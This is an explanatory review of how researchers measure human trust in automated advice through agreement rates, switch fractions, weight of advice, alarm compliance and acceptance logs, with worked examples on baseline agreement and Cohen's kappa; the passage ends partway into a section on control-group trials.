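# Agreement with automated advice as a measure of trust, and how it relates to reported trust

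## What is an agreement rate, and why is it read as a sign of trust?

Many automated systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a scanner flags a suitcase and a screener decides whether to open it, or a program suggests a diagnosis and a doctor accepts or overrules it. To measure how far people trust such a system, researchers often calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of a person's final choices that match the system's recommendations.

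Suppose a person judges 100 yes-or-no cases with an automated aid that recommends an answer to each. If 87 of the person's final answers match the recommendations, the agreement rate is 87%. Some researchers treat this rate as a direct behavioural measure of trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a robot study in which Wang and Pynadath divided the number of decisions that matched the robot's recommendation by the total number of decisions. They used this measure alongside a trust questionnaire, and called trust appropriate when both measures matched the robot's actual reliability.

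Yet a person can reach 87 matches for very different reasons. They may trust the aid and follow it. They may know the work well and reach most of the same answers alone. Or they may have a deadline and accept whatever the aid suggests, despite thinking poorly of it.

### An attitude and a behaviour

Most of this research cites the definition of trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on how people use automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Uncertainty means that the person being advised cannot simply see whether the recommendation is right, and vulnerability means that they stand to lose something if it is wrong.

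Experiments often leave out part of this. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) surveyed 83 papers to see whether researchers had included vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude when they set up and measured trust. They found that the papers did not fully include these elements, and they warn that some of the studies may have measured something other than trust. If the person with the 100 cases has nothing to gain or lose from the answers, it is doubtful that the 87 matches involve trust at all under Lee and See's definition.

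Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an aid's output. Many papers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call it dependence. Agreement is weaker than reliance because it requires only that the person's answer match the aid's. A person who decides on "yes" before looking at the aid, and then sees that it also recommends "yes", has agreed with it without relying on it.

Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to explain how an attitude leads to a behaviour. In this model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. In the example, the person sees the aid get several cases right and comes to believe it is accurate. This belief leads to an attitude of trust, then to an intention to go along with the aid on hard cases, and finally to accepting its answer.

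An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. People can therefore trust a system equally but behave differently, or behave alike despite quite different attitudes.

### Two ways to arrange the task

The meaning of an agreement rate also depends on when the person sees the advice. Psychologists who study advice-taking developed the judge-adviser arrangement, in which a person (the judge) makes a choice, sees a recommendation and then chooses again. In the one-step arrangement, the person sees the recommendation from the start, and the researcher records only the final choice.

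With the one-step arrangement, the researcher has only the total of 87 matches. With the judge-adviser arrangement, the researcher can break that total down. Suppose 78 of the person's first choices already matched the aid's recommendations, and the person kept all of them. In the other 22 cases, the person initially disagreed with the aid and switched to its answer in nine. The total is still 87, but the person visibly changed their mind in only nine of those cases.

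Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used this arrangement with 72 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. The participants read short profiles from 1994 census data and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. After practice rounds, they judged 40 profiles. For each one, they made a prediction, saw information from an AI model, and chose either their own prediction or the model's as the final answer. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one.

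When a participant's first prediction matched the one the model displayed, the program entered it as the final answer with no further action from the participant. Every such case raised the agreement rate, so Zhang and colleagues regard the share of disagreements in which people switched to the model's prediction as "a stricter measure of trust", though they report both measures. In some conditions they hid the model's prediction, and participants had to decide whether to hand over the case without knowing the model's answer. Participants hand over a case deliberately, but they may match the model's answer without deciding to rely on it.

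The judge-adviser arrangement is now usual in at least part of the field. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used the two-step protocol and four used the one-step protocol, with some using both. The review excluded studies that measured only agreement or switching, so the proportions may differ in the wider literature.

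### How behaviour came to stand for trust

The practice grew out of two largely separate fields. One is human-factors research on people who supervise automated machinery. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people relate to automation much as it governs how they relate to each other. In the late 1980s Shoshana Zuboff described paper mill operators who rejected the automated controllers their employers had installed. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), experimental work began in earnest with Muir's papers of the 1980s and Lee and Moray's work in 1991.

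In a typical experiment of this kind, participants ran a simulated industrial process and could leave part of it to the automation or control it by hand. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, asked operators to rate their trust and recorded how much they used the automation. Trust and use were closely related. Operators used the automation they trusted, did the work by hand where they distrusted it, and watched the automation less when they trusted it more.

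Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could help predict how operators would divide the work between themselves and the machine. Later researchers often did the reverse and inferred trust from use. That inference is riskier, especially when the task changes from operating a machine to answering questions with a classifier's advice. An operator who leaves a pump on automatic has chosen to do so, but a person whose answer matches a classifier's may not have made any choice about the classifier.

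Sheridan also linked trust closely to dependence. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, recalls an early paper on military command and control that listed seven properties bearing on trust, including the user's dependence on the automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, credits Sheridan's 1989 work with the idea that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to. Patton sees this as an early precedent for treating trust and dependence as nearly the same thing.

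The other root is the psychology of advice between people. Many researchers in that field treated a person's movement towards an adviser's opinion as a measure of trust in that adviser. They had some evidence for this. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust Is a Two-Way Street*, cite work by Sniezek and Van Swol from 2001 in which trust in an adviser predicted how readily people took the advice. When computer scientists began to test AI advice on human participants, they adopted the advice researchers' tasks and measures, along with their interpretation of behaviour as trust.

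### The case for measuring behaviour

People who design and deploy automated aids mostly care about what users do. A doctor might rate a system six out of seven on a trust scale, but that rating doesn't help the patient if the doctor overrules a correct recommendation. Zhang and colleagues say they measure trust through choices because reported trust may be a poor guide to trusting behaviours, and the behaviours "are what ultimately matter" in such tasks.

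Agreement is also read as a sign of trust because following a recommendation exposes a person to the consequences if it is wrong, while ticking a box marked "I trust this system" carries no such risk. Kohn and colleagues classify agreement as risk-taking, using a well-known model of trust between people in organisations. On that view, behaviour shows people accepting the vulnerability that is part of the definition of trust, while a questionnaire only records what they say about it. This argument holds only when people have something at stake, and Vereschak and colleagues' survey gives reason to check whether they do.

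*The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) lists several problems with questionnaires: people give the answers they think are desirable, use the scale differently from one another, and may not know themselves well. Kohn and colleagues add that a questionnaire interrupts the task and can change it. Researchers therefore either give questionnaires rarely, and miss much of how trust changes in between, or give them at the end and rely on participants' memory. Choices are already part of the task, and a computer can log every one without the participant noticing. This also makes them attractive to engineers who want a system to adjust to its user during the task.

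Some evidence on prediction supports the same view. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, used data from three earlier projects to examine what best predicted whether people would comply with an AI's recommendations. People's early behaviour predicted compliance better than a popular inventory of their predisposition to trust, and it required no survey. This is strong support for using early behaviour to forecast compliance, but weaker evidence that compliance measures trust, because past behaviour may predict later behaviour for reasons unrelated to trust, such as habit or skill at the task. The inventory also measured a general disposition to trust rather than trust in the particular system.

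Some authors define trust as a behaviour or as a state of being at risk, and Sheridan allows it to be measured by what people say, write or do. If trust is defined as the act of using the automation, that act is an excellent measure of it. But under this definition, a person who follows an aid under orders while expecting it to fail also counts as trusting it.

### The case for keeping trust and behaviour apart

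Those on the other side start from Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. If that definition is right, researchers have to ask people about their trust, because behaviour is at best one of its effects. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", a line that later papers repeat.

Kohn and colleagues see practical merits in behavioural measures, but describe inferring trust from behaviour as an inverse problem. Predicting what a trusting person will tend to do is fairly easy, but inferring the cause of a behaviour is much harder, because several causes can produce the same behaviour. A badly trained or overworked operator may rely on a system despite distrusting it. In the example, the researcher sees 87 matches and has to guess whether trust or something else produced them.

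Researchers who use only a questionnaire may wrongly assume that people who report trust will rely on the system, and those who record only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people who rely on the system trust it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) point out both errors in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI is explainable AI, the attempt to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people). An experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) shows that reported trust and reliance can differ. Participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

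Confusing the two can also make studies seem to disagree when they may not. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019 on whether explanations increase trust in AI. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which they relied on the machine's prediction. Explanations raised that percentage. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale, and explanations did not change the scores. Both results may be right, since an explanation could lead people to follow a system more often without changing how they feel about it. The tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot prove that the different measures caused the different results.

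Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Patton also gives a reason to care about trust even when it does not alter behaviour. An operator with too much to do may have to depend on a system without trusting it, and may then suffer stress and keep checking the system at the expense of other work. That operator's logged choices could look the same as those of a colleague who trusts the system and works calmly.

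Some reviewers, such as Raees and Papangelis, now distinguish perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which shows in what they do. This is clearer than using one word for both, but the term "demonstrated trust" still assumes that the behaviour demonstrates trust, which is the point in dispute. "Reliance" avoids that assumption, though even it may be too strong a term for a bare count of matching answers.

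How much the dispute matters depends on what a researcher wants to know. Counting matches is enough to find out how often people's decisions end up the same as the aid's, but the reasons for the matches become important when predicting what will happen under new conditions. If the person with the 87 matches was following the aid because of a deadline, the figure may drop once the deadline is gone, while a person who trusted the aid might carry on as before. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with a direct measure, such as a questionnaire, to help separate trust from causes like workload. They found that researchers seldom check one against the other.

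## How are agreement and its relatives computed?

Researchers compute several measures from people's choices, and the agreement rate is the simplest. The others differ in which cases they count and what the researcher must record.

| Measure | Formula | What the researcher must record |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final choices that match the recommendation ÷ all choices | recommendations and final choices |
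| Switch fraction | changes to the recommended answer ÷ cases where the pre-advice choice differed from it | recommendations, pre-advice choices and final choices |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | all three numbers |
| Compliance with alerts | alerts the person acts on ÷ all alerts | each alert and the response to it |
| Reliance on silence | cases without an alert in which the person takes no action ÷ all cases without an alert | each case without an alert and what the person did |
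| Acceptance rate | recommendations accepted ÷ recommendations shown | a log of recommendations and user actions |
| Override rate | recommendations rejected or replaced ÷ recommendations shown | a log of recommendations and user actions |

### Agreement rate and switch fraction

Suppose a person judges each of 100 yes-or-no cases before seeing the aid's recommendation. The person's initial answer matches the recommendation in 74 cases, as often happens when the person and the aid are both fairly accurate, and differs in the other 26. After seeing the recommendations, the person keeps all 74 matching answers and switches to the aid's answer in 13 of the 26. The agreement rate is (74 + 13) ÷ 100, or 87%. The switch fraction is 13 ÷ 26, or 50%.

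If the person never abandons a choice that already matched the advice, the agreement rate equals the share of cases that matched before the advice was shown, plus the remaining share multiplied by the switch fraction. For this person, that is 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.50 = 0.87. Raising the switch fraction by ten percentage points would raise this person's agreement rate by only 2.6 points. The person in the earlier example, who switched in nine of 22 disagreements, also had an agreement rate of 87%, but a switch fraction of 41%.

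The agreement rate needs the least data, since it uses only the recommendations and the final answers. Researchers can therefore compute it even for one-step experiments, in which participants make no choice before seeing the advice. Its main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between people who relied on the advice and people who would have given the same answer without it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give this as the reason other researchers use the switch fraction or the weight of advice instead.

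The switch fraction excludes the 74 cases in which the person and the aid agreed from the start. This makes it a better measure of people changing their minds, but it also excludes any influence the aid had in those cases. For example, a person who was unsure of an answer may see that the aid agrees and stop checking. The switch fraction does not count this reliance because the person's answer stayed the same.

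It also rests on fewer cases. If the 26 disagreements are independent, the 95% margin of error around the 50% is about 19 percentage points, so the difference between 50% and 41% could easily be chance. The margin around the agreement rate, which uses all 100 cases, is about seven points. The problem gets worse when people and aids are both very accurate, because they seldom disagree. With only five disagreements, a single switch moves the fraction by 20 points.

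Readers need to check the denominator of a published switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis describe the measure in their text as how often users change their initial decision after seeing the advice, but their formula counts only switches to the AI's answer and divides them by the number of initial disagreements. In the example, this gives 50%, whereas dividing the same 13 switches by all 100 cases would give 13%. The names also vary. Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers count only cases where the person and the automation initially disagreed, and call the result compliance.

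Tasks with more than two possible answers raise another difficulty. A doctor might first suspect bronchitis, see the aid suggest pneumonia, and settle on asthma. The advice may well have prompted the change, but it does not count as a switch under the formula because the final answer differs from the aid's.

### Weight of advice

Counting exact matches works badly when the answer is a number, because an answer of 139 would count as disagreement with a recommendation of 140. Researchers can instead measure how far the final estimate is from the advice, but like the agreement rate, this distance doesn't show how much the person's answer changed after seeing the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final prediction close to a model's may follow a large change of mind or almost none, since the person's first prediction may already have been close.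 The weight of advice is high in the first case and low in the second.

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person covers. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140, and settles on 120 has covered 20 of the 40 units, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. An average of 0.5 across many cases could come from a person who always goes halfway, or from one who fully adopts half of the recommendations and ignores the rest.

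The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review gives the formula upside down, which would turn the 0.5 in the example into 2. That version also uses absolute distances, so it doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. A person who went from 100 down to 80 after advice of 140 would get the same score as the person who went up to 120. With the formula the right way up and the signs kept, the first person scores −0.5 and the second 0.5.

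#### Small gaps and odd values

The formula for weight of advice divides by the distance between the advice and the first estimate, so it becomes unstable when that distance is small. Suppose the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 102. A person who then changes their estimate to 110 gets a weight of advice of 5, though the advice may have had little to do with the change. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

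Researchers often handle such cases with two rules. An exclusion rule drops cases where the gap is below some minimum. A truncation rule sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. These rules can greatly change a person's average. If the weight of advice is 0.3 in nine cases and 5 in the tenth, the average is 0.77 with neither rule, 0.37 with truncation, and 0.30 with the tenth case excluded.

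Both rules also discard information. Truncation turns −0.5 into 0, so a person who moved away from the advice looks like one who ignored it. This matters for measuring trust, because moving away may be a sign of active distrust. Exclusion removes the cases in which the person and the aid nearly agreed, which may be most cases when a skilled person uses a good aid.

#### One set of forecasts, two sets of weights

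Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, computed advice weights in more than one way from the same data. In an online game that was part of a university course assignment, 69 participants played city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In each round they made a forecast, could receive numerical advice, and then made a final forecast. The game presented the advice as coming from the city's own "enterprise" AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had set every recommendation in advance.

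For the rounds with a single source of advice, Liu and Sinchaisri first fitted one weight per source to all participants' forecasts together, using least squares, which minimizes the total squared prediction error. The fitted weights were 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. They then calculated the weight of advice for each round, excluded gaps of less than five units, truncated the values to between 0 and 1, and averaged them. The averages were 0.44 for the human expert, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.38 for the enterprise AI, which had the highest weight by the first method.

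The exclusion and truncation rules had little effect on the results. When Liu and Sinchaisri repeated the averaging with different minimum gaps, with and without truncation, they got 0.38 to 0.39 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI, and 0.42 to 0.45 for the human expert. Small gaps were rare in this game, so the five-unit minimum removed only three of 414 rounds.

Averaging the weight on advice across rounds gives every round about the same influence, but fitting a single weight by least squares gives each round influence in proportion to the square of the gap between the first forecast and the advice. Suppose a person ignores advice that is 10 units from their first forecast and moves 80% of the way towards advice that is 100 units away. The average weight is 0.40. The fitted weight is (10² × 0 + 100² × 0.8) ÷ (10² + 100²), or 0.79, because the second round has a hundred times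 the influence of the first.

The higher fitted weights imply that participants in the game tended to move a larger share of the way towards the advice when the gap was large. By contrast, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes several earlier experiments, including one by Minson and colleagues (2011), in which people gave less weight to advice further from their own estimate. In either case, the weight depends on the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate, as well as on what the person thinks of the adviser. Two equally trusted aids could therefore get different weights if one gives advice further from the person's first estimates.

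Neither ranking of the three sources in the forecasting game is firm. The confidence intervals around the fitted weights overlap heavily, the differences between the averages could be due to chance, and each source came with different tasks in a fixed order. The difference in level between the methods matters more in practice. A reader who compared a fitted weight of 0.65 from one study with an average of 0.38 from another might conclude that people relied far more on the first aid, even though the same behaviour can produce both numbers.

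In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) argue that measures that divide one difference by another cause several measurement problems and limit researchers to one kind of experiment. They propose mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average weight people give to a source and how much individuals differ from that average. It avoids this division and can handle several sources at once.

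But a regression of this kind needs enough cases from each person. Liu and Sinchaisri had only two rounds per participant for each source, so they estimated weights for the group rather than for individuals. When participants saw advice from both AI systems, the fitted weights were 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast. Group weights describe how people combined the advice overall, but they cannot show whether the participants who trusted an AI more also moved further towards it.

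### Alarms: acting on an alert and trusting silence

An alarm gives advice both by sounding and by staying silent. In 2004, the engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no action or precautions while it is silent. Reliance more generally means acting on an aid's output, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for this narrower sense. Kohn and colleagues describe compliance as active and reliance as passive, since a person can rely on a silent alarm by doing nothing.

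People with the same agreement rate can differ in compliance and reliance on silence. Suppose a baggage scanner checks 200 suitcases and flags 20. One screener opens 10 of the flagged suitcases and none of the others. A second screener opens all 20 flagged suitcases and 10 that the scanner passed. Both agree with the scanner in 190 of 200 cases, or 95%. But the first screener's compliance is 50% and reliance on silence is 100%, while the second screener's figures are 100% and about 94%.

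The first screener behaves as if many of the scanner's alerts are false, and the second as if it misses dangerous items. Both could be reasonable, because false alarms and misses are separate properties of an alarm. Compliance should depend on how often an alert is right, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is right. A designer can usually reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other. If the scanner flags suitcases on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer dangerous items but raise more false alarms. A screener may then sensibly ignore some alerts and still feel safe when there is no alert.

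The pooled rate also depends on how often the alarm sounds. In this example the scanner flags only 10% of the suitcases, so the rate mostly reflects what screeners do when the scanner is silent. If the scanner flagged 100 of the 200 suitcases and the first screener still opened half of the flagged ones and none of the others, the agreement rate would fall from 95% to 75%, even though the screener responded to alerts and silence as before.

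Reliance on silence is the harder of the two to interpret because inaction leaves little evidence, and a screener who has stopped paying attention would score 100%.

### Acceptance and override rates from logs

Products that give advice seldom ask users for their own answer first. Researchers who study these products outside experiments therefore often work from logs, which record what the system recommended and what the user did next. The usual measures are the acceptance rate and the override rate. Both are easy to collect in large numbers, but without a record of the user's choice before the advice, neither shows what the user would have done alone.

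Acceptance and override rates also depend on which recommendations the researcher counts. Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations and users open 600 of them. They accept 480, override 60, and take no action on the other 60. The acceptance rate is 48% if the researcher counts all recommendations, 80% if only those opened, and 89% if only those accepted or overridden. The corresponding override rates are 6%, 10%, and 11%. If a paper reports an acceptance rate without its denominator, readers can't tell which of the three it is.

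The forecasting game shows why it matters whether users received the advice. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. With a ten-character code and ten seconds, they tried to get the advice in 59 of 138 rounds and succeeded in 41. With eight seconds, they tried in 58 rounds and succeeded in 27. A log of only successful access would show use of the advice falling from 30% to 20% of rounds, even though participants tried to get it almost equally often.

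An average rate can also hide large differences between people. Each of the 69 participants had two rounds with four-character codes, and overall they obtained the advice in 51% of these rounds. But 29 participants obtained it in both rounds, 28 in neither, and only 12 in one. If everyone had had the same chance of obtaining it in each round, about 34 people would have obtained it once.

What counts as acceptance depends on the software. Pressing an "accept" button is deliberate, but if the software applies each recommendation unless the user steps in, a recommendation the user never noticed will be logged as accepted. Overrides are clearer because the user has to act. Kohn and colleagues treat taking over from automation as the opposite of reliance, and cite studies of an automated parking system in which drivers' interventions were associated with distrust. But they also report Lee and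 Moray's proposal that operators dislike switching between manual and automatic control. If so, people may leave a system running for some time after they begin to doubt it, and a low override rate would overstate their trust.

Kohn and colleagues warn that turning counts into proportions can introduce statistical error. Four acceptances out of five and 400 out of 500 both give a rate of 0.8, but the second rate is far more certain. A single rate for a whole session also hides changes in behavior, as when a user accepts everything until the system makes a mistake and then accepts very little.

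When an aid writes text, there may be no single recommendation to accept or override. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output the user adopts, for example by counting words or suggestions. They also suggest measuring the edit distance between the user's draft and the final text, adjusted for length. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

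### How common each measure is

Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, eight reported the agreement rate, which the review calls the agreement fraction. Eight reported the switch fraction according to the main text, but the review's list of studies includes only seven. One reported the weight of advice, which is unsurprising because nearly all the experiments asked people to choose between categories rather than estimate numbers. More experiments used measures that depend on whether the advice or the final answer was right. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 reported over-reliance.

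Twenty of the experiments used the two-step procedure, so most of the researchers had the pre-advice choices needed to compute a switch fraction, but they did not report one.

The review covers only experiments that measured appropriate reliance, so these counts do not describe the whole field. Elsewhere, the agreement rate is probably more common than eight in 22, and the two-step procedure is probably less common, because several measures of appropriate reliance require a choice before the advice. The counts also reflect the habits of a few researchers. All seven experiments on the switch-fraction list also reported the agreement rate. Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju co-wrote five of them, and Shuai Ma led the other two.

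## How much agreement would there be without any trust?

A person who never looks at an aid will still match many of its recommendations, because both are often right. Researchers need to know this baseline agreement before they can treat an agreement rate as a sign of trust. They can estimate it from how accurate the person and the aid are, or measure it directly.

### Accurate judges mostly agree

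A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the person and the aid match when both are right and also when both are wrong. Let p be the person's accuracy without the aid, and q the aid's accuracy. If their errors are independent, so that the person is no more likely to slip on the cases the aid gets wrong, then:

baseline agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a person is right in 80% of cases and an aid is right in 90%, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so baseline agreement is 74%. The person in the earlier example started from this baseline and reached 87% by switching in half of the disagreements. An expert who is right in 95% of cases would agree with the aid 86% of the time without ever looking at it, so the agreement rate barely distinguishes this expert from the person who switched in half of the disagreements.

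In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) use the same formula to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks. They point out that two accurate observers must agree on many images by chance alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) puts the expected agreement at 90.5% for two independent observers who are each 95% accurate.

Baseline agreement also rises with the aid's accuracy, provided the person does better than guessing. For the person who is right 80% of the time, baseline agreement is 56% with an aid that is 60% accurate and 74% with one that is 90% accurate. An experiment comparing these two aids would show 18 percentage points more agreement with the more accurate one even if participants never saw the advice.

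### More than two answers

With several possible answers, two judges can both be wrong and still disagree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, deal with this in comparing language models on multiple-choice questions. They assume that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so for k options:

baseline agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ÷ (k − 1)

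When the person is 80% accurate and the aid is 90% accurate, moving from two options to four lowers the baseline only from 74% to about 73%, because they are rarely both wrong. The number of options matters more when both are often wrong. With accuracies of 50% and 60%, the baseline is 50% for two options and 37% for four.

However, wrong answers are seldom spread evenly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on one dataset, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. People and models also tend to give some of the same wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports moderate correlations between the probabilities that language models give to wrong options and how often students choose them. The formula therefore tends to underestimate the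 baseline, though only slightly when both judges are accurate. If the weak pair gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong, their baseline with four options would be 50% instead of 37%.

### When the same cases are hard for both

The person's and the aid's errors may not be independent, because some cases, such as blurred X-rays, are hard for both. Suppose both always get half of the cases right. On the other, harder half, the person is right 60% of the time and the aid 80%. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 90%. They agree on all the easy cases and on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, of the hard ones, so baseline agreement is 78%, compared with 74% if their errors were independent.

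Cases that are hard for the person can also be easy for the aid, and vice versa. If the two never err on the same case, the baseline falls to 70%. With these two accuracies, it can lie anywhere between 70% and 90%, depending on how much the errors overlap. In general, the baseline equals the value given by the formula for independent errors plus twice the covariance between whether the person is right and whether the aid is right.

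Studies have found that the errors of people and AI systems overlap to different degrees, and even in different directions. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen networks that were standard at the time. On line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the two groups' errors overlapped little more than chance would predict. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of how well people and AI models detect synthetic legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models in which images they judged correctly. The paper calls these correlations weak, but a correlation of 0.30 would raise the baseline for the 80% and 90% pair from 74% to 81%.

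*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found the reverse pattern across 19 types of question. The types that people found harder tended to be easier for AI models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models had more trouble with counting objects and reading text in images. Because this comparison is between types of question, it is weak evidence about a task made up of one type, but it is a good reason not to assume that shared difficulty always raises the baseline.

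Direct measurements of baseline agreement exist for some common tasks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets to test a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. A tie occurs when the first person, unaided, disagrees with the AI, so the share of cases without a tie is the baseline agreement. It ranged from 51% for spotting fake hotel reviews to 80% for experienced doctors classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos.

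The formula for independent errors predicts agreement fairly well on the two datasets for which Berger and colleagues discuss both human and AI accuracy. For the hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, it gives 51% agreement, the same as measured. For judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, it gives 76% agreement, against a measured 78%.

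### One agreement rate, many levels of influence

The earlier formula linking the agreement rate to the switch fraction also works with baseline agreement, again provided that people never abandon an answer that already matched the advice:

final agreement = baseline + (1 − baseline) × switch fraction

The same 87% can then come from very different amounts of influence.

| Baseline agreement | Switch fraction needed to reach 87% | Percentage points added by the advice |
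|---|---|---|
| 50% (a person who guesses) | 74% | 37 |
| 74% (80% accurate, independent errors) | 50% | 13 |
| 78% (80% accurate, shared difficulty) | 41% | 9 |
| 86% (95% accurate, independent errors) | 7% | 1 |

In practice, most agreement with advice may have occurred without it. Berger and colleagues estimate that people disagreed with correct AI advice in 21% of all cases and adopted it in 34% of those. They disagreed with wrong advice in another 13% of cases and adopted it in 20% of those. These figures imply that advice raised agreement from roughly 66% to 76%. A researcher who used the 76% to measure trust would mostly be counting answers that people would have given without advice.

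### Why Cohen's kappa does not help

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to check whether two raters agree by more than chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* that kappa estimates chance agreement only from how often each rater gives each answer. This limits its use as a correction for the agreement expected without trust.

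If the expert and the aid both answer "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. Kappa is then 0.72 for the expert who ignores the aid and 0.74 for the less accurate person who switched in half of the disagreements. Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected between two raters who answer without looking at the case, whereas the expert and the aid both use the case and agree because both are usually right. Kappa is therefore useful for judging whether two doctors' diagnoses are interchangeable, but not whether one doctor influenced the other.

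Kappa also changes with how common each answer is. Suppose that only 10% of cases are truly "yes" and that the expert and the aid are each as accurate on "yes" cases as on "no" cases. The expert still ignores the aid and their agreement rate is still 86%, but kappa drops from 0.72 to 0.48.

Geirhos and colleagues avoid the first problem by calculating kappa on whether each answer is right, which makes the formula for independent errors the benchmark for chance. The expert who ignores the aid then scores zero. But this "error consistency" was designed to compare how two systems solve a task, and it is a poor measure of influence. In the example with easy and hard cases, a person who never sees the aid scores 0.15 because the same cases are hard for both. When people do see advice, it also affects their final accuracy, which is used to calculate the benchmark. The person who switched in half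 of the disagreements, regardless of whether the aid was right, would score 0.41.

### Recording a choice before the advice

The judge-adviser arrangement is the more direct remedy. The researcher can count how often people's initial answers match the advice, without assuming anything about accuracy or shared difficulty. The researcher also doesn't need to know the right answers, which helps in fields such as medicine and law, where they may emerge late or never.

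Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the switch fraction expressed as a probability, which requires the person's own first answer. They argue that reliance cannot be defined when that answer matches the AI's, because the final choice follows both. The definition assumes that people form their own judgement and also consult the AI, so it fits someone who answers before reading the advice better than someone who reads the advice and never works on the case.

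The first answer can come long before the second. In one of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, doctors classified lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos without advice, then did so again with AI advice at least two weeks later. The gap makes people less likely to repeat their first answers, but they will change some answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. On a yes-or-no question, a doctor who answers 10% of cases differently on a second viewing will appear to have switched to the AI's answer in 10% of disagreements. The same doctor will also appear to have switched away from the AI's answer in 10% of the cases where the two first agreed, so researchers can use the rate of switching away to judge how much switching is noise.

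Asking people to answer before they see the advice can change how they treat it, and few workplaces require this. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) therefore infer reliance with a cognitive model, a mathematical description of how people reach decisions, without asking each person for a first answer.

### Comparing people with and without advice

The other remedy is a control group that judges the same cases without advice. Its agreement with the hidden recommendations is the baseline. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release arrested people without a deposit or require cash bail. An algorithm produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge received it only at randomly chosen hearings.

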